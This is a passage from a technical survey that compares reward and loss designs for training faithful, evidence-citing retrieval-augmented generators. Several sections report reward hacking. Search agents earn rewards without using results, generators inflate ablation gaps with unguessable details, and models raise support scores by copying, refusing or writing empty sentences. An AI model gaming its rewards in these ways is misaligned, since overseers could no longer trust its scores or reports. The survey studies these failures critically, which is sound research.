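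Chuang and colleagues also tried training without annotated citations. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer questions, used ContextCite to add citations to about 11,000 of the answers, and fine-tuned the model on the results. The fine-tuned model's F1 was 65.7, and adding both preference optimisation and best-of-N selection raised it to 71.5.

F1 here comes from GPT-4o's judgement of whether the cited sentences support the statement. The reward did not use GPT-4o, so F1 is a separate test of support, but it does not test faithfulness. Chuang and colleagues describe their citations as contributive, but the only evidence that the generator used the cited sentences is the ablation reward. When the generator can already answer from its training, all ten candidates have rewards near zero, and best-of-N selection still picks one.

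### CTRL-RAG: a reward for needing the document

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, reward the whole response. Their training questions come from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, where annotators have marked the supporting documents. For each response y, they compute its log-probability with all the documents in the prompt, then again with each supporting document removed in turn. The reward starts from the largest fall:

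gap = log p(y | all documents) − min log p(y | all documents except d), taking the minimum over the supporting documents d

This is the leave-one-out score of the most important supporting document. The reward for a response of T tokens is then

R = gap / √T if the gap is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise

The threshold removes small gaps, which may be noise, and negative ones, which can arise when a document contradicts the generator's memory. Tan and colleagues set the threshold at 1 after inspecting responses that scored below it. More than 95% of these contained no recognisable information from the supporting documents.

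Dividing the gap by √T reduces the advantage of longer responses. The gap is a sum over tokens, so it can grow with length. If each token contributes 0.5, the gap is 8 for 16 tokens and 32 for 64 tokens. Dividing by T would give 0.5 in both cases, while dividing by √T gives 2 and 4, so the longer response still scores higher, but by less than it would with no division. In the experiments, a generator trained with no length correction soon wrote repetitive text up to the maximum length. Dividing by T kept responses at their original length and slowed learning. With √T, responses grew longer for a while, then their length levelled off.

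The reward R does not depend on whether the answer is correct. Tan and colleagues therefore rescale R within each group of responses, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and then set it to 0 for any response that does not contain the correct answer.

Take the William Preston question again, where passage D names the film and E its writer. Suppose a 16-token response has a log-probability of −4 with all the passages, −9 without D and −12 without E. The gap is −4 − (−12) = 8, which is above the threshold, and R = 8/√16 = 2. With three other responses in the group, GRPO would produce the following:

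| Response | Gap | Tokens | R | Rescaled | Correct | Final reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer from D and E | 8 | 16 | 2 | 0.67 | Yes | 0.67 | +1.5 |
| Longer answer from D and E | 6 | 36 | 1 | 0.33 | Yes | 0.33 | +0.3 |
| Answer from memory | 0.5 | 16 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | −0.9 |
| Wrong name, copied from E | 12 | 16 | 3 | 1 | No | 0 | −0.9 |

Training discourages a correct answer from memory as strongly as a wrong one. The rescaling sets the lowest score in every group to zero, even if that response is correct and came from the documents. Because the gap is a leave-one-out score, a response that relies on two copies of the same fact can fall below the threshold.

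Tan and colleagues started from Qwen3 models they had fine-tuned to answer from documents. The table compares rewards for models that reason before they answer. The average covers seven datasets, including PRGB, which uses placeholders to keep the model's own knowledge out of the test.

| Reward | 8B: average | 8B: PRGB | 30B: average | 30B: PRGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 81.6 | 84.7 | 80.3 | 84.5 |
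| Correct answer | 83.6 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 85.9 |
| Correct answer and correct citations | 83.9 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 86.4 |
| Gap | 83.8 | 88.1 | 85.0 | 89.5 |
| Gap, with the gate | 85.0 | 89.4 | 84.9 | 88.9 |

The advantage on PRGB is smaller when the models answer without reasoning first. In that setting, the 8B model scored 76.6 whether it was rewarded for the gap or for a correct answer, and the 30B model scored 78.7 with the gap and 78.3 with the best conventional reward. Tan and colleagues describe a margin of more than three points in every comparison, but their own results contradict this.

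They also compared the gate with adding the two rewards, which lets a wrong answer still receive some reward. The gate gave higher accuracy on the question-answering datasets (83.7 against 82.7) but a slightly lower PRGB score (79.3 against 80.0).

### Two ways for the gap to grow

The reward depends on a difference, so it can rise for two reasons. For the 16-token response above, either of these changes adds 3 to the gap:

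| | Log-probability with all passages | Log-probability without E | Gap | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −4 | −12 | 8 | 2 |
| Likelier with the passage | −1 | −12 | 11 | 2.75 |
| Less likely without the passage | −4 | −15 | 11 | 2.75 |

A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so a more confident reading of the passages can add at most 4 to this gap, while the log-probability without the passage can keep falling indefinitely. Tan and colleagues' training curves are consistent with this. They tracked perplexity, which is higher when a text is less probable. With all the documents present, perplexity dropped early in training and then levelled off. With the key document removed, it rose steadily throughout.

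Tan and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that the generator relies less on memory and more on the documents. Another possible cause is that the generator learned to include details that nobody could guess without the document. When they scored individual tokens, document numbers such as "2" and "3" consistently scored high, as did specific dates. Including a document's number makes a response harder to predict without that document, but it doesn't make the answer depend more on the document.

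Accuracy is a better guide here than perplexity. Tan and colleagues define Reference Reliance as the generator's accuracy with documents minus its accuracy without them. Their final 30B model scored 55.9 points (83.8% − 27.9%), compared with 42.9 for the public instruction-tuned Qwen3 model of the same size. Accuracy without documents stayed about the same throughout training, so the generator did not widen the gap by forgetting what it knew.

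Reference Reliance and PRGB both improved, and both differ from the gap that the generator was trained on. This is the strongest separate evidence of faithfulness for any of the three methods. But these results are averages, so they cannot show which answers came from the documents. The final model could still answer more than a quarter of the questions from memory.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can also penalise a generator for a correct answer that contradicts the documents. If the generator is given the 1985 article that names Bonn as the capital and answers "Berlin" from memory, that answer has no positive gap and gets no reward. "Bonn" also gets no reward if the gate is on, but without the gate it could get a high one.

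### Proof-of-Use: does the agent react to changed evidence?

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied search agents, which are generators that can call several search tools before they answer. Developers usually reward such agents for a valid format and a correct final answer. Ma and colleagues found that an agent can earn both rewards without using the search results in its reasoning, which they call tool-call hacking.

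After each search, their agent must begin its reasoning with a verdict, "yes" or "no", on whether the results were helpful. If the verdict is "yes", it must also cite the documents it found helpful. A citation reward checks only the form of this output, giving +1 to each step where the tags are well formed, the verdict matches the citation, and the cited documents exist, and −1 to any other step.

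A perturbation reward then tests whether the verdict depends on the documents. Let q be the agent's probability of saying "yes" at one randomly chosen step. If it said "yes", the training software replaces the contents of the cited documents with off-topic text. If it said "no", the software replaces one document with a passage that a language model has written to look relevant. The agent's new probability of "yes" is q′, and

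reward = q − q′ after a "yes", and q′ − q after a "no"

An agent whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when the cited documents turn into off-topic text therefore earns 0.7.

The last component grades the final answer. Early in training, it mostly measures whether a checker finds the answer supported by the cited documents. As average accuracy improves, the weight shifts towards correctness, which another language model judges against a reference answer. The total reward is the mean of the three components, or −1 if the overall format is invalid. Ma and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on search sessions written by GPT-5, then trained it with GRPO.

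The perturbation reward is weaker than intended because it tests the agent's verdict on each document, not its answer. An agent could judge every document accurately and still answer from memory. The verdict can also rest on topic alone. An agent that says "yes" to anything about Berlin and "no" to anything else would pass both kinds of test, even though it would call the nightlife passage helpful. After a "no", the agent is even rewarded for accepting an invented passage, whether or not the passage is true.

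The fairest comparison is with DeepResearcher+, an agent that Ma and colleagues trained with the same tools but only the usual rewards for format and correctness. The table shows word overlap with the reference answer (F1) and the share of answers that a language model judged correct.

| Dataset | F1: DeepResearcher+ | F1: Proof-of-Use | Judged correct: DeepResearcher+ | Judged correct: Proof-of-Use |
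|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 50.3 | 54.9 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 61.2 | 68.3 | 67.4 | 78.0 |
| Natural Questions | 37.9 | 45.5 | 58.7 | 67.2 |
| TriviaQA | 76.0 | 77.6 | 82.1 | 89.6 |
| MuSiQue | 23.0 | 29.0 | 26.5 | 34.1 |
| Bamboogle | 68.9 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 74.6 |
| PopQA | 51.1 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 61.2 |

F1 is the more independent of the two measures, because the other, a language model's verdict on correctness, was also part of the reward. On F1, agents with a single search source still beat Proof-of-Use on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and Bamboogle, by 0.8 to 1.5 points. Fine-tuning on the GPT-5 sessions alone produced a much weaker agent, with 45.5% of HotpotQA answers judged correct, so reinforcement learning accounts for most of the improvement. It is less clear how much of that came from the perturbation reward. Testing two steps per session instead of one made training steadier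 and improved the final result. Removing the support component made training unstable and often caused it to collapse.

The Proof-of-Use agent also handled unfamiliar tools better than the original DeepResearcher. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it scored 45.6 with a specialist search tool it had never used in training, compared with 38.9 for DeepResearcher. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered Proof-of-Use's score by 1.7 points and DeepResearcher's by 7.1.

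Ma and colleagues offer two further kinds of evidence that the agent uses what it finds. The first is that Proof-of-Use varied its tools with the task, while DeepResearcher+ sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the tool that reads web pages. This shows better planning, but an agent that plans its searches well can still ignore the results. The second comes closer to measuring faithfulness. They replaced the text of the search results with the single word "content". DeepResearcher carried on as if it had found the information, while Proof-of-Use marked the results as unhelpful and turned to another tool. They say that this contrast was consistent, but they give only one example and no rate. The test also resembles the training, which had already rewarded the agent for lowering its verdict when the results were corrupted. Changing a fact in the results, as Abbas and colleagues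 did with passages, would have been a more independent test.

### Which model computes the score?

All three methods score a generator with its own probabilities, but SelfCite fixes the scores before training begins. The generator scores its citation lists, and the researchers build preference pairs that stay the same throughout training. Chuang and colleagues also repeated the procedure for three rounds, each time using the newly trained generator to score new examples. F1 kept rising, but most of the improvement came in the first round.

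CTRL-RAG and Proof-of-Use recompute their scores with the model being trained. In CTRL-RAG, both likelihoods that make up the gap, with and without the documents, can therefore drift. This does no harm within one GRPO group, because the same version of the generator scores every response and training only compares them. Over many steps, however, a rising reward curve is weak evidence of progress, because updates that make all responses less likely without their documents raise rewards even if the responses have not improved.

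A common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving too far from a frozen copy of the original. Tan and colleagues tried this penalty at four strengths, and training collapsed within 20 steps each time. They left it out, arguing that the penalty conflicts with a reward for making responses more probable.

*SignRAG* (2026) describes a retrieval-based system for translating sign language. Its reward is the difference between two scores for the same output, one from the model in training with retrieval and one from a frozen copy without it. The model therefore cannot increase the reward by lowering the probability it gives the output without retrieval. But the difference reflects the effect of training as well as the effect of retrieval. Suppose training raises the model's average log-probability per token from −1 to −0.5, both with and without retrieval. The reward rises by 0.5 because the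 frozen copy's score stays the same, even though retrieval contributes no more than before.

Gao and Marttinen (2026), in *MAVEN*, avoid both problems by using a separate frozen model, Qwen3-4B, for every score. They train a model to collect evidence from a long text by adding passages to a memory, linking them and dropping misleading ones. They reward each action for how much it helps the frozen model predict the correct answer, and use a leave-one-out score to give extra credit to passages that remain at the end. On LongBench v2, a set of difficult questions about long texts, this improved three models by 3.2 to 4.0 points over the strongest comparable training method. The scores keep the same meaning throughout training, but they describe which passages help Qwen3-4B, so they are not attributions of the trained model's own answers. A separate test on 150 examples also measured whether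 the model had kept the right evidence, not whether its answers relied on it.

### Training attention towards the evidence

A developer can also put the explanation score directly into a differentiable loss. *ProbeRAG*, the method in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), does this with attention, for cases where a retrieved passage contradicts what the generator remembers. GPT-4o splits the passages into single statements, and a filter keeps those closest to the question. A small classifier then reads the generator's internal activity and marks the statements that conflict with its memory. Training adds a loss that falls as later tokens pay more attention to the marked ones:

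L(attention) = average of (1 − attention from token i to marked token j), over all marked tokens j and the tokens i from j onwards

L = (1 − λ) × L(answer) + λ × L(attention)

The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers with and without this step. The test contexts contain conflicts, many of them made by replacing a true fact with a false one. The correct answer is the one that follows from the context.

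| Test | Llama-3.1-8B: with / without | Qwen3-8B: with / without | Mistral-7B: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithEval | 64.4 / 50.9 | 61.6 / 54.2 | 62.9 / 57.6 |
| ConFiQA, several conflicts | 87.7 / 80.4 | 89.7 / 84.8 | 89.7 / 86.1 |
| SQuAD, with conflicts | 53.3 / 40.2 | 55.7 / 51.5 | 53.6 / 49.8 |

Accuracy on altered facts is a different measure from attention and a reasonable test of faithfulness. The training questions also came from ConFiQA, so the other two tests are more convincing. With Qwen3-8B on SQuAD, AdaCAD scored higher than the method, at 67.4. AdaCAD adjusts the generator's probabilities as it writes and needs no training.

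Accuracy peaked when λ, the weight of the loss, was between 0.1 and 0.3, then fell. Attention to the marked statements kept rising with λ until it levelled off at around 0.5. More attention to those statements leaves less for the question and the other evidence. A developer who judged the training by attention alone would have set λ too high.

As with the attention-based rerankers, trained attention is no longer good evidence of what the generator would have used without that training. Luo and colleagues' AttnComp avoids this problem by training only its separate filter.

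*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides data for losses of this kind. An AI research agent built the dataset and drafted the paper under human supervision. The dataset contains 99,094 questions from SQuAD and TriviaQA, each with a passage in which software has replaced the answer with another name, date or number of the same type. In one passage, Kiyomori replaces Saint Bernadette as the person to whom the Virgin Mary appeared at Lourdes. Each entry includes the original and altered passages, so a developer can locate the changed words and train a model to attend to them. Developers can also use the dataset to test faithfulness.

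The replacements are sometimes clumsy. A passage about the actor David Soul places his birth in "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentions the Amritsar White Sox, because the software replaced "Chicago" everywhere. All 200 entries in a quality check passed, but the check covered only the SQuAD half and mostly repeated conditions the software had already enforced. In one of the printed TriviaQA examples, the new answer is "Sri Lanka", but the altered passage still has "Maldives". A loss that trained the generator to attend to that passage would direct it to text that contradicts the answer it had to give.

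Ju and colleagues have not yet trained a model on the data, so its effect on faithfulness is unknown. Training on it could also make generators rely too heavily on retrieved passages. A generator that learns to answer "Amritsar" whenever the passage gives that answer has learned to follow passages even when their claims are implausible, and it would probably repeat the 1985 article's claim about Bonn as well.

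## Does it help to train on rationales written or marked by people and models?

In datasets such as Faithfulness-QA, software plants the answer. For other data, people can mark the decisive words in a document, or a language model can write out the reasons for an answer. Researchers call both kinds of explanation rationales. Unlike an attribution score, a rationale describes what a model should use. Researchers train models on rationales in the hope that better reasons will also lead to better results.

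### CERA: teaching a retriever which words matter

In *Beyond Topical Similarity*, Vargas, Valem and colleagues (2026) used a method called Contrastive Evidence Rationale Attention (CERA) to train a retriever to find evidence in medical papers. They used 3,393 clinical trial reports from Evidence Inference 2.0. Each query asks how a treatment compares with an alternative on some outcome, and experts have marked the words in the report that answer it. The retriever has to rank the chunk containing those words above the other chunks of the same report.

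The experts' marks enter the training twice. They first decide which chunks count as good examples. The bad examples are the five unmarked chunks with the most subjective language, according to a standard text-analysis library. With s for the retriever's score, the loss for each pair is

L(ranking) = max( 0, s(bad chunk) − s(good chunk) + 0.2 )

The marks also supply a target for the retriever's attention. The retriever, Contriever, represents a chunk by the vector of a special first token, and CERA averages that token's attention to each word over the heads of the last layer. In the target, words outside the marked evidence get nothing. Inside it, nouns and verbs have a weight of 1, adjectives 0.9, numbers 0.7 and prepositions 0.3. Take the sentence "Aspirin reduces stroke risk compared to placebo in clinical trials", with "reduces stroke risk compared to placebo" marked. Scaled to add up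 to one, the target is about 0.19 for each of the five nouns and verbs and 0.06 for "to". The full loss is

L = L(ranking) + λ × KL( target ‖ attention )

This is the KL loss of attention distillation, with a person's marks in place of a generator's attention.

In the results below, mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages 1 divided by the position of the first correct chunk. The next two columns show how much the retrieval score drops when the retriever is given only the words its explanation highlights (lower is better), and when it is given everything except those words (higher is better). The last column measures how much the explanation overlaps with the experts' marks.

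| Retriever | MRR | Evidence found in top 10 | Loss with only highlighted words | Loss without highlighted words | Overlap with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Contriever | 0.106 | 20.4% | 0.427 | 0.173 | 0.520 |
| Trained with ordinary bad examples | 0.329 | 63.6% | – | – | – |
| Trained with subjective bad examples, λ = 0 | 0.430 | 74.4% | 0.207 | 0.106 | 0.524 |
| The same, λ = 0.01 | 0.417 | 73.5% | 0.125 | 0.117 | 0.529 |
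| The same, λ = 0.05 | 0.393 | 71.1% | 0.094 | 0.111 | 0.528 |

The whole improvement in ranking comes from the choice of bad examples. Training the attention lowered MRR, and stronger training lowered it further. All the runs used one random seed, so the small drop at λ = 0.01 could be noise, but the larger drop at 0.05 also suggests that the training hurts. Rankings got worse mostly near the top, since the share of evidence found in the top 50 stayed at about 98%. Vargas and colleagues suggest that strong alignment ties the attention too rigidly to the rationales. This could be a problem in the aspirin sentence, for example, where the target gives "Aspirin" no attention although a query about aspirin would name it.

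Elsewhere they report an advantage over ordinary bad examples in all seven training configurations they tried, and they credit it to the alignment. But that comparison changed both the bad examples and the attention loss, and the version without the attention loss did even better.

The explanations did improve on one measure. With λ = 0.05, the highlighted words alone preserved much more of the retrieval score. But overlap with the experts' marks, which the loss was supposed to increase, hardly changed. This may be because the published formula applies a softmax to attention weights that already add up to one, which flattens them. In a chunk of 128 tokens, no token could receive more than about 2%, so the attention could never come close to a target of 19%. If the code follows the formula, it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to where the experts put their marks.

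### Written reasons for a reranker and a generator

A language model can write rationales far more cheaply than experts can mark them. Jia, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Relevance and Reasoning*, used them to train a reranker. In their method, RADIO, a language model receives a question and its correct answer and explains why the answer is correct. It does not see any documents. An encoder turns the rationale and each of 20 retrieved documents into vectors, and each document gets the score

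score = α × similarity to the rationale + (1 − α) × original retrieval score

after rescaling both parts to the same range. The top document becomes the good example and six documents from below third place become the bad ones, for a contrastive loss.

The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B with three rerankers. Jia, Xu and colleagues also trained each reranker on labels from five other methods, including REPLUG, and the middle columns give the best of these.

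| Reranker | Natural Questions: original | Best other labels | RADIO | TriviaQA: original | Best other labels | RADIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-base | 29.3 | 34.1 | 35.1 | 54.5 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| gte-large | 28.0 | 35.2 | 35.7 | 55.0 | 61.1 | 61.3 |
| bge-reranker-base | 33.7 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 61.1 | 61.5 | 61.5 |

Training without rationales therefore achieves most of the gain over the original rerankers. RADIO adds at most one point on Natural Questions and 0.2 on TriviaQA. The closest test of the rationale's effect sets α to 0, which keeps the training the same but takes the labels from the retrieval score alone. This did worse than a mixture of retrieval and rationale scores, but the result appears only as a point on a graph. Using the rationale alone gave 35.9% with the third reranker, compared with 36.7% for the mixture.

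The rationale could help through its reasoning, or because it repeats the question's words and the correct answer. For "where was Ada Lovelace born?", the rationale would mention her birth, so a passage about her death in London would match it less well. But a plain string such as "Ada Lovelace born London" might produce much the same ranking, and no experiment in the study rules this out.

Ranaldi, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Eliciting Critical Reasoning in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models via Contrastive Explanations*, trained the generator instead. In their method, Contrastive-RAG, GPT-4 reads a question and five documents and works through four steps:

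1. Pick out the most useful passages.
2. Argue which of them are relevant and which are not, comparing them with each other.
3. Combine these arguments into one explanation.
4. Give a short answer.

From about 10,000 attempts, Ranaldi and colleagues kept 2,000 that ended in a correct answer and passed a check that no document or step was missing, then fine-tuned Llama-2 models to write the same kind of text. Prompting alone was not enough for these small models. The 7-billion-parameter version did slightly worse with the four-step instructions than with ordinary ones, while GPT-4o did better.

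Their study includes a direct comparison with training on answers alone. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in percentages of correct answers:

| Fine-tuning data | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 47.8 | 55.6 | 23.2 |
| Answers only | 36.8 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 67.5 |
| Full explanations and answers | 40.2 | 56.4 | 68.4 | 79.2 |
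| The same, without step 2 | 31.6 | 50.8 | 59.8 | – |
| The same, with the steps in random order | 32.0 | 52.6 | 57.0 | – |
| Explanations that led to wrong answers | 27.2 | 48.6 | 54.2 | 30.8 |

Training with explanations improved results by 2.0 to 11.7 points over training on answers alone, the clearest gain from rationales in any of these systems. Explanations without the contrast, or in the wrong order, were worse than no explanations, so extra text alone does not produce the gain.

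The last row comes closest to testing whether the content of the explanations matters, but it changes both the reasoning and the answers. Explanations that led to wrong answers probably contain bad reasoning, but they also teach the model those wrong answers, which would lower accuracy even if the model ignored the reasoning.

### Rewarding the evidence trace

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent RAG*, had the generator write its own rationale and rewarded it for naming the right evidence. Their system, TRACE, must first list the numbers of the useful paragraphs, then write an analysis that cites them, then answer. Putting the list first is meant to prevent post-rationalisation. The training questions come from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, which mark the supporting paragraphs for each question.

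The generator earns 1 for a valid format, 1 for a correct answer, and 1 for listing exactly the marked paragraphs or 0.5 for listing at least one of them. A response that is perfect on all three counts gets a bonus of 10. For the William Preston question, where passages D and E are needed and F is irrelevant, the rewards would be:

| Response | Format | Answer | List | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
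| Correct, lists D and E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 13 |
| Correct, lists D, E and F | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Wrong, lists D and E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Correct from memory, lists D and E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 13 |

Averaged over the three datasets, Qwen2.5-7B gave exact answers to 35.7% of questions before training, 49.5% after GRPO with rewards for format and correctness only, and 56.3% with TRACE. Its evidence lists also improved, and their score on HotpotQA rose from 68.3 before training to 91.3. The evidence reward explains only part of TRACE's 6.8-point lead over ordinary GRPO, because TRACE also uses a different estimate of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Ren and colleagues found that this change made training more stable and more accurate.

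A run without the bonus casts more doubt on the role of the list. These are its scores on HotpotQA:

| Training step | Exact answers | Evidence list |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 58.4% | 86.2 |
| 50 | 58.8% | 81.9 |
| 75 | 58.2% | 29.5 |
| 95 | 60.4% | 13.6 |

Since any overlap with the marked paragraphs earns at least half credit, a score of 13.6 means that at most 27% of the final responses listed any of them. Accuracy still rose. Ordinary GRPO reached 53.4% on the same questions and full TRACE 62.8%, and the run kept about three-quarters of that advantage despite its poor evidence lists. Ren and colleagues conclude that the bonus stops the model from taking shortcuts. This holds for the lists, but the run also suggests that the answers depended very little on them. The model may still have used the right paragraphs in its analysis without listing them.

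### The case for penalising wrong reasons

The idea behind these methods is older than RAG. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, addressed the problem that several different rules often fit the training data equally well. They cite a model that learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk for pneumonia patients. Asthma actually raises the risk, but the asthmatic patients in the records had done well because they received better care. More data of the same kind would not correct such a rule. But if an explanation faithfully describes what the model does, training the explanation to match expert knowledge should make the behaviour match it too.

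An expert marks features that should not matter, with A = 1 for a marked feature and 0 for the rest. The loss then penalises the model's sensitivity to the marked ones:

L = prediction loss + λ₁ Σ ( A × ∂/∂x Σ log ŷ )² + λ₂ Σ θ²

Here x is an input feature, the inner sum adds the log-probabilities ŷ of all classes, and the last term is a standard penalty on large parameters θ. Ross and colleagues penalised wrong reasons instead of rewarding right ones because even an important feature can have a small gradient when the model is confident.

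In one experiment, each image of a handwritten digit had a grey square in its corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. A network trained with the squares marked as irrelevant scored about 96% on the test images, matching a network trained on images without squares.

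The content of the marks mattered here because they identified the one misleading feature. But Ross and colleagues also note that if A is 1 everywhere, the penalty contains no expert knowledge, yet earlier research had found that penalising all the gradients can improve performance on new data. A gain from training on rationales could therefore come from the penalty itself rather than the rationales.

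### When random marks work as well as human ones

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, found a case of this in visual question answering (VQA), where a model answers questions about images. The model can often answer correctly without using the image, for example by answering "yellow" to every question about the colour of a banana. The VQA-CPv2 dataset reveals this by making different answers common in the training and test sets. Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on the dataset by training the model's gradients to favour image regions that people considered important.

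Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the human marks reversed, so that the unimportant regions counted as important, and then with random marks.

| Marks used in training | HINT: test accuracy | SCR: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Reversed | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, new in every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

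The differences between the kinds of marks were not statistically significant. All of them lowered accuracy on the training set, from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%, and Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra loss works by reducing the model's tendency to favour common answers. When the common answers were the same in training and testing, the methods lowered test accuracy, from 64.4% to 61.3% even with human marks. To check this explanation, they replaced the marks with a loss that pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Applied to 1% of the training data, this loss gave an accuracy of 48.9%.

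Models trained on human marks relied on relevant regions more often than models trained on random ones, although about 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's still did not rely on them. As with CERA, the explanations improved without any benefit to the task.

### The replies

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, accepted the criticism of the earlier methods and tried to make better use of the human marks. They train the model to answer correctly from the important regions alone, be uncertain when it sees only unimportant ones, ignore changes to unimportant regions, and give explanations that agree with the marks. They ran the random control themselves. The table shows accuracy on test sets where the common answers differ from those in training.

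| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Answers, with random regions hidden | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| VisFIS, human marks | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random marks | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

So the content of human marks can help. The gap between the last two rows overstates the benefit, because random marks do harm in VisFIS by teaching the model to answer confidently from regions that do not contain the answer. The second row is a fairer comparison, since it also hides parts of the image but uses no information about which parts matter. Human marks improve on that row by about 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI and 2 to 3 points on the other two datasets.

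Ying and colleagues also looked at individual predictions on CLEVR-XAI. When an explanation was faithful, the model had about a 90% chance of answering correctly if the explanation agreed closely with the human marks, and about a 12.5% chance if agreement was poorest. When the explanation was unfaithful, agreement was almost unrelated to correctness. This fits Ross and colleagues' argument that changing an explanation changes the model's behaviour only if the explanation describes that behaviour.

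A second reply is that the marks are inaccurate. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) points out that a common method selects relevant objects by their position in the image. In the GQA training data, this method selects an average of 5.4 objects per question, while matching by meaning selects 2.6, so more than half of the "relevant" objects are irrelevant. If the real marks are that noisy, we should expect a smaller gap between them and random marks, and failing to find one is weaker evidence that good marks would not help.

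### The control that a retrieval study would need

A retrieval study would need to train at least three versions of the system, using the same examples, losses and amount of computation, and several random seeds for each. One version would use the real rationales, one would use rationales of the same length and form but with the wrong content, and one would use none. The version without rationales is needed because wrong rationales can do harm, as in VisFIS, and so make the real ones look better than they are. The study would show that the content helps only if the version with real rationales did better than both others.

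None of the four retrieval studies ran this control.

| System | Closest comparison in the study | Missing version |
|---|---|---|
| CERA | No attention loss | The same number and kinds of words marked at random in each good chunk |
| RADIO | Labels from the retrieval score alone | The question and answer as plain text, without reasons |
| Contrastive-RAG | Answers only, and explanations that led to wrong answers | Correct answers after explanations that swap the relevant and irrelevant passages |
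| TRACE | Rewards for format and correctness only | A reward for listing a randomly chosen set of paragraphs |

For CERA, a control that trained attention on random words would test the explanations more than the ranking, because the experts' rationales did not improve the ranking. If the retriever still kept most of its score using only the highlighted words, the experts' marks would not be responsible for the improvement in its explanations.

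## How do generators raise a citation or support score without better grounding?

Expert marks and written rationales exist for relatively few questions, but a support reward needs neither. A checker can compare any answer with the retrieved passages and count how many of its statements the passages support. In several experiments from 2026, though, generators trained on such rewards raised their scores by copying, refusing to answer or writing sentences with almost no content.

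### From human raters to automatic checkers

The first of these rewards relied on human ratings. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that backs each answer with a quotation from a web page. Software limited its quotations to text that appears on the page. Human raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply to the question and whether the quotation was enough to show that it was true. A smaller model learned to predict the raters' preferences from 33,242 pairs of responses, and its predictions served as the reward.

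When the reward model also picked the best of up to 64 samples, raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers to factual questions both plausible and supported, and 67% of its answers to questions that needed an explanation. Some responses met one condition without the other. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page that says so. The quotation supports the reply, which doesn't answer the question. A supported answer can also be false. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, and raters accepted the answer as plausible and supported. On TruthfulQA, raters judged 59.3% of responses plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were true and informative.

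Menick and colleagues point out that their method does nothing to ensure that a quotation reflects the model's reasons for its answer. The model writes the answer before the quotation, so the quotation may be a post-rationalisation.

Later work replaced the raters with automatic checkers. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, split the reward into three parts. They added 0.2 for each reference fact in the answer, each sentence that its cited passages supported, and each citation that helped to support its sentence, and subtracted 0.2 for each failure on any of these. Attaching each reward to the relevant sentence or citation worked better in almost every comparison than giving the whole answer one score.

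On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, the share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 74.8% to 77.8%, and the share of reference answers included rose from 35.6% to 40.1%. On ELI5, a set of "how" and "why" questions, the citation score rose much more, from 49.7% to 60.9%, but the share of reference facts included fell from 12.0% to 11.5%. The citation scores use the same measures as the reward, so they are weak evidence that the citations improved.

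Huang and colleagues also trained on the citation rewards alone. On QAMPARI, the share of correct items found fell from 17.5% to 12.6%, and citations did not improve. They also noticed that trained models stayed closer to the wording of the passages, but did not measure how much of the improvement came from this.

### Why copying raises a support reward

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured copying in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. They counted a word as copied if it belonged to a run of at least five words that also appeared in the passages. They classed a sentence as copied if at least half of its words were copied, and as authored otherwise. They prompted the models to answer in their own words and without citations. The reward R was the share of sentences that a checker marked as supported.

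Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a authored. Let s_c and s_a be the shares of each kind that the checker accepts. Then

R = ( n_c × s_c + n_a × s_a ) / n

Writing ρ for n_c / n, the share of sentences that are copied, turns this into

R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

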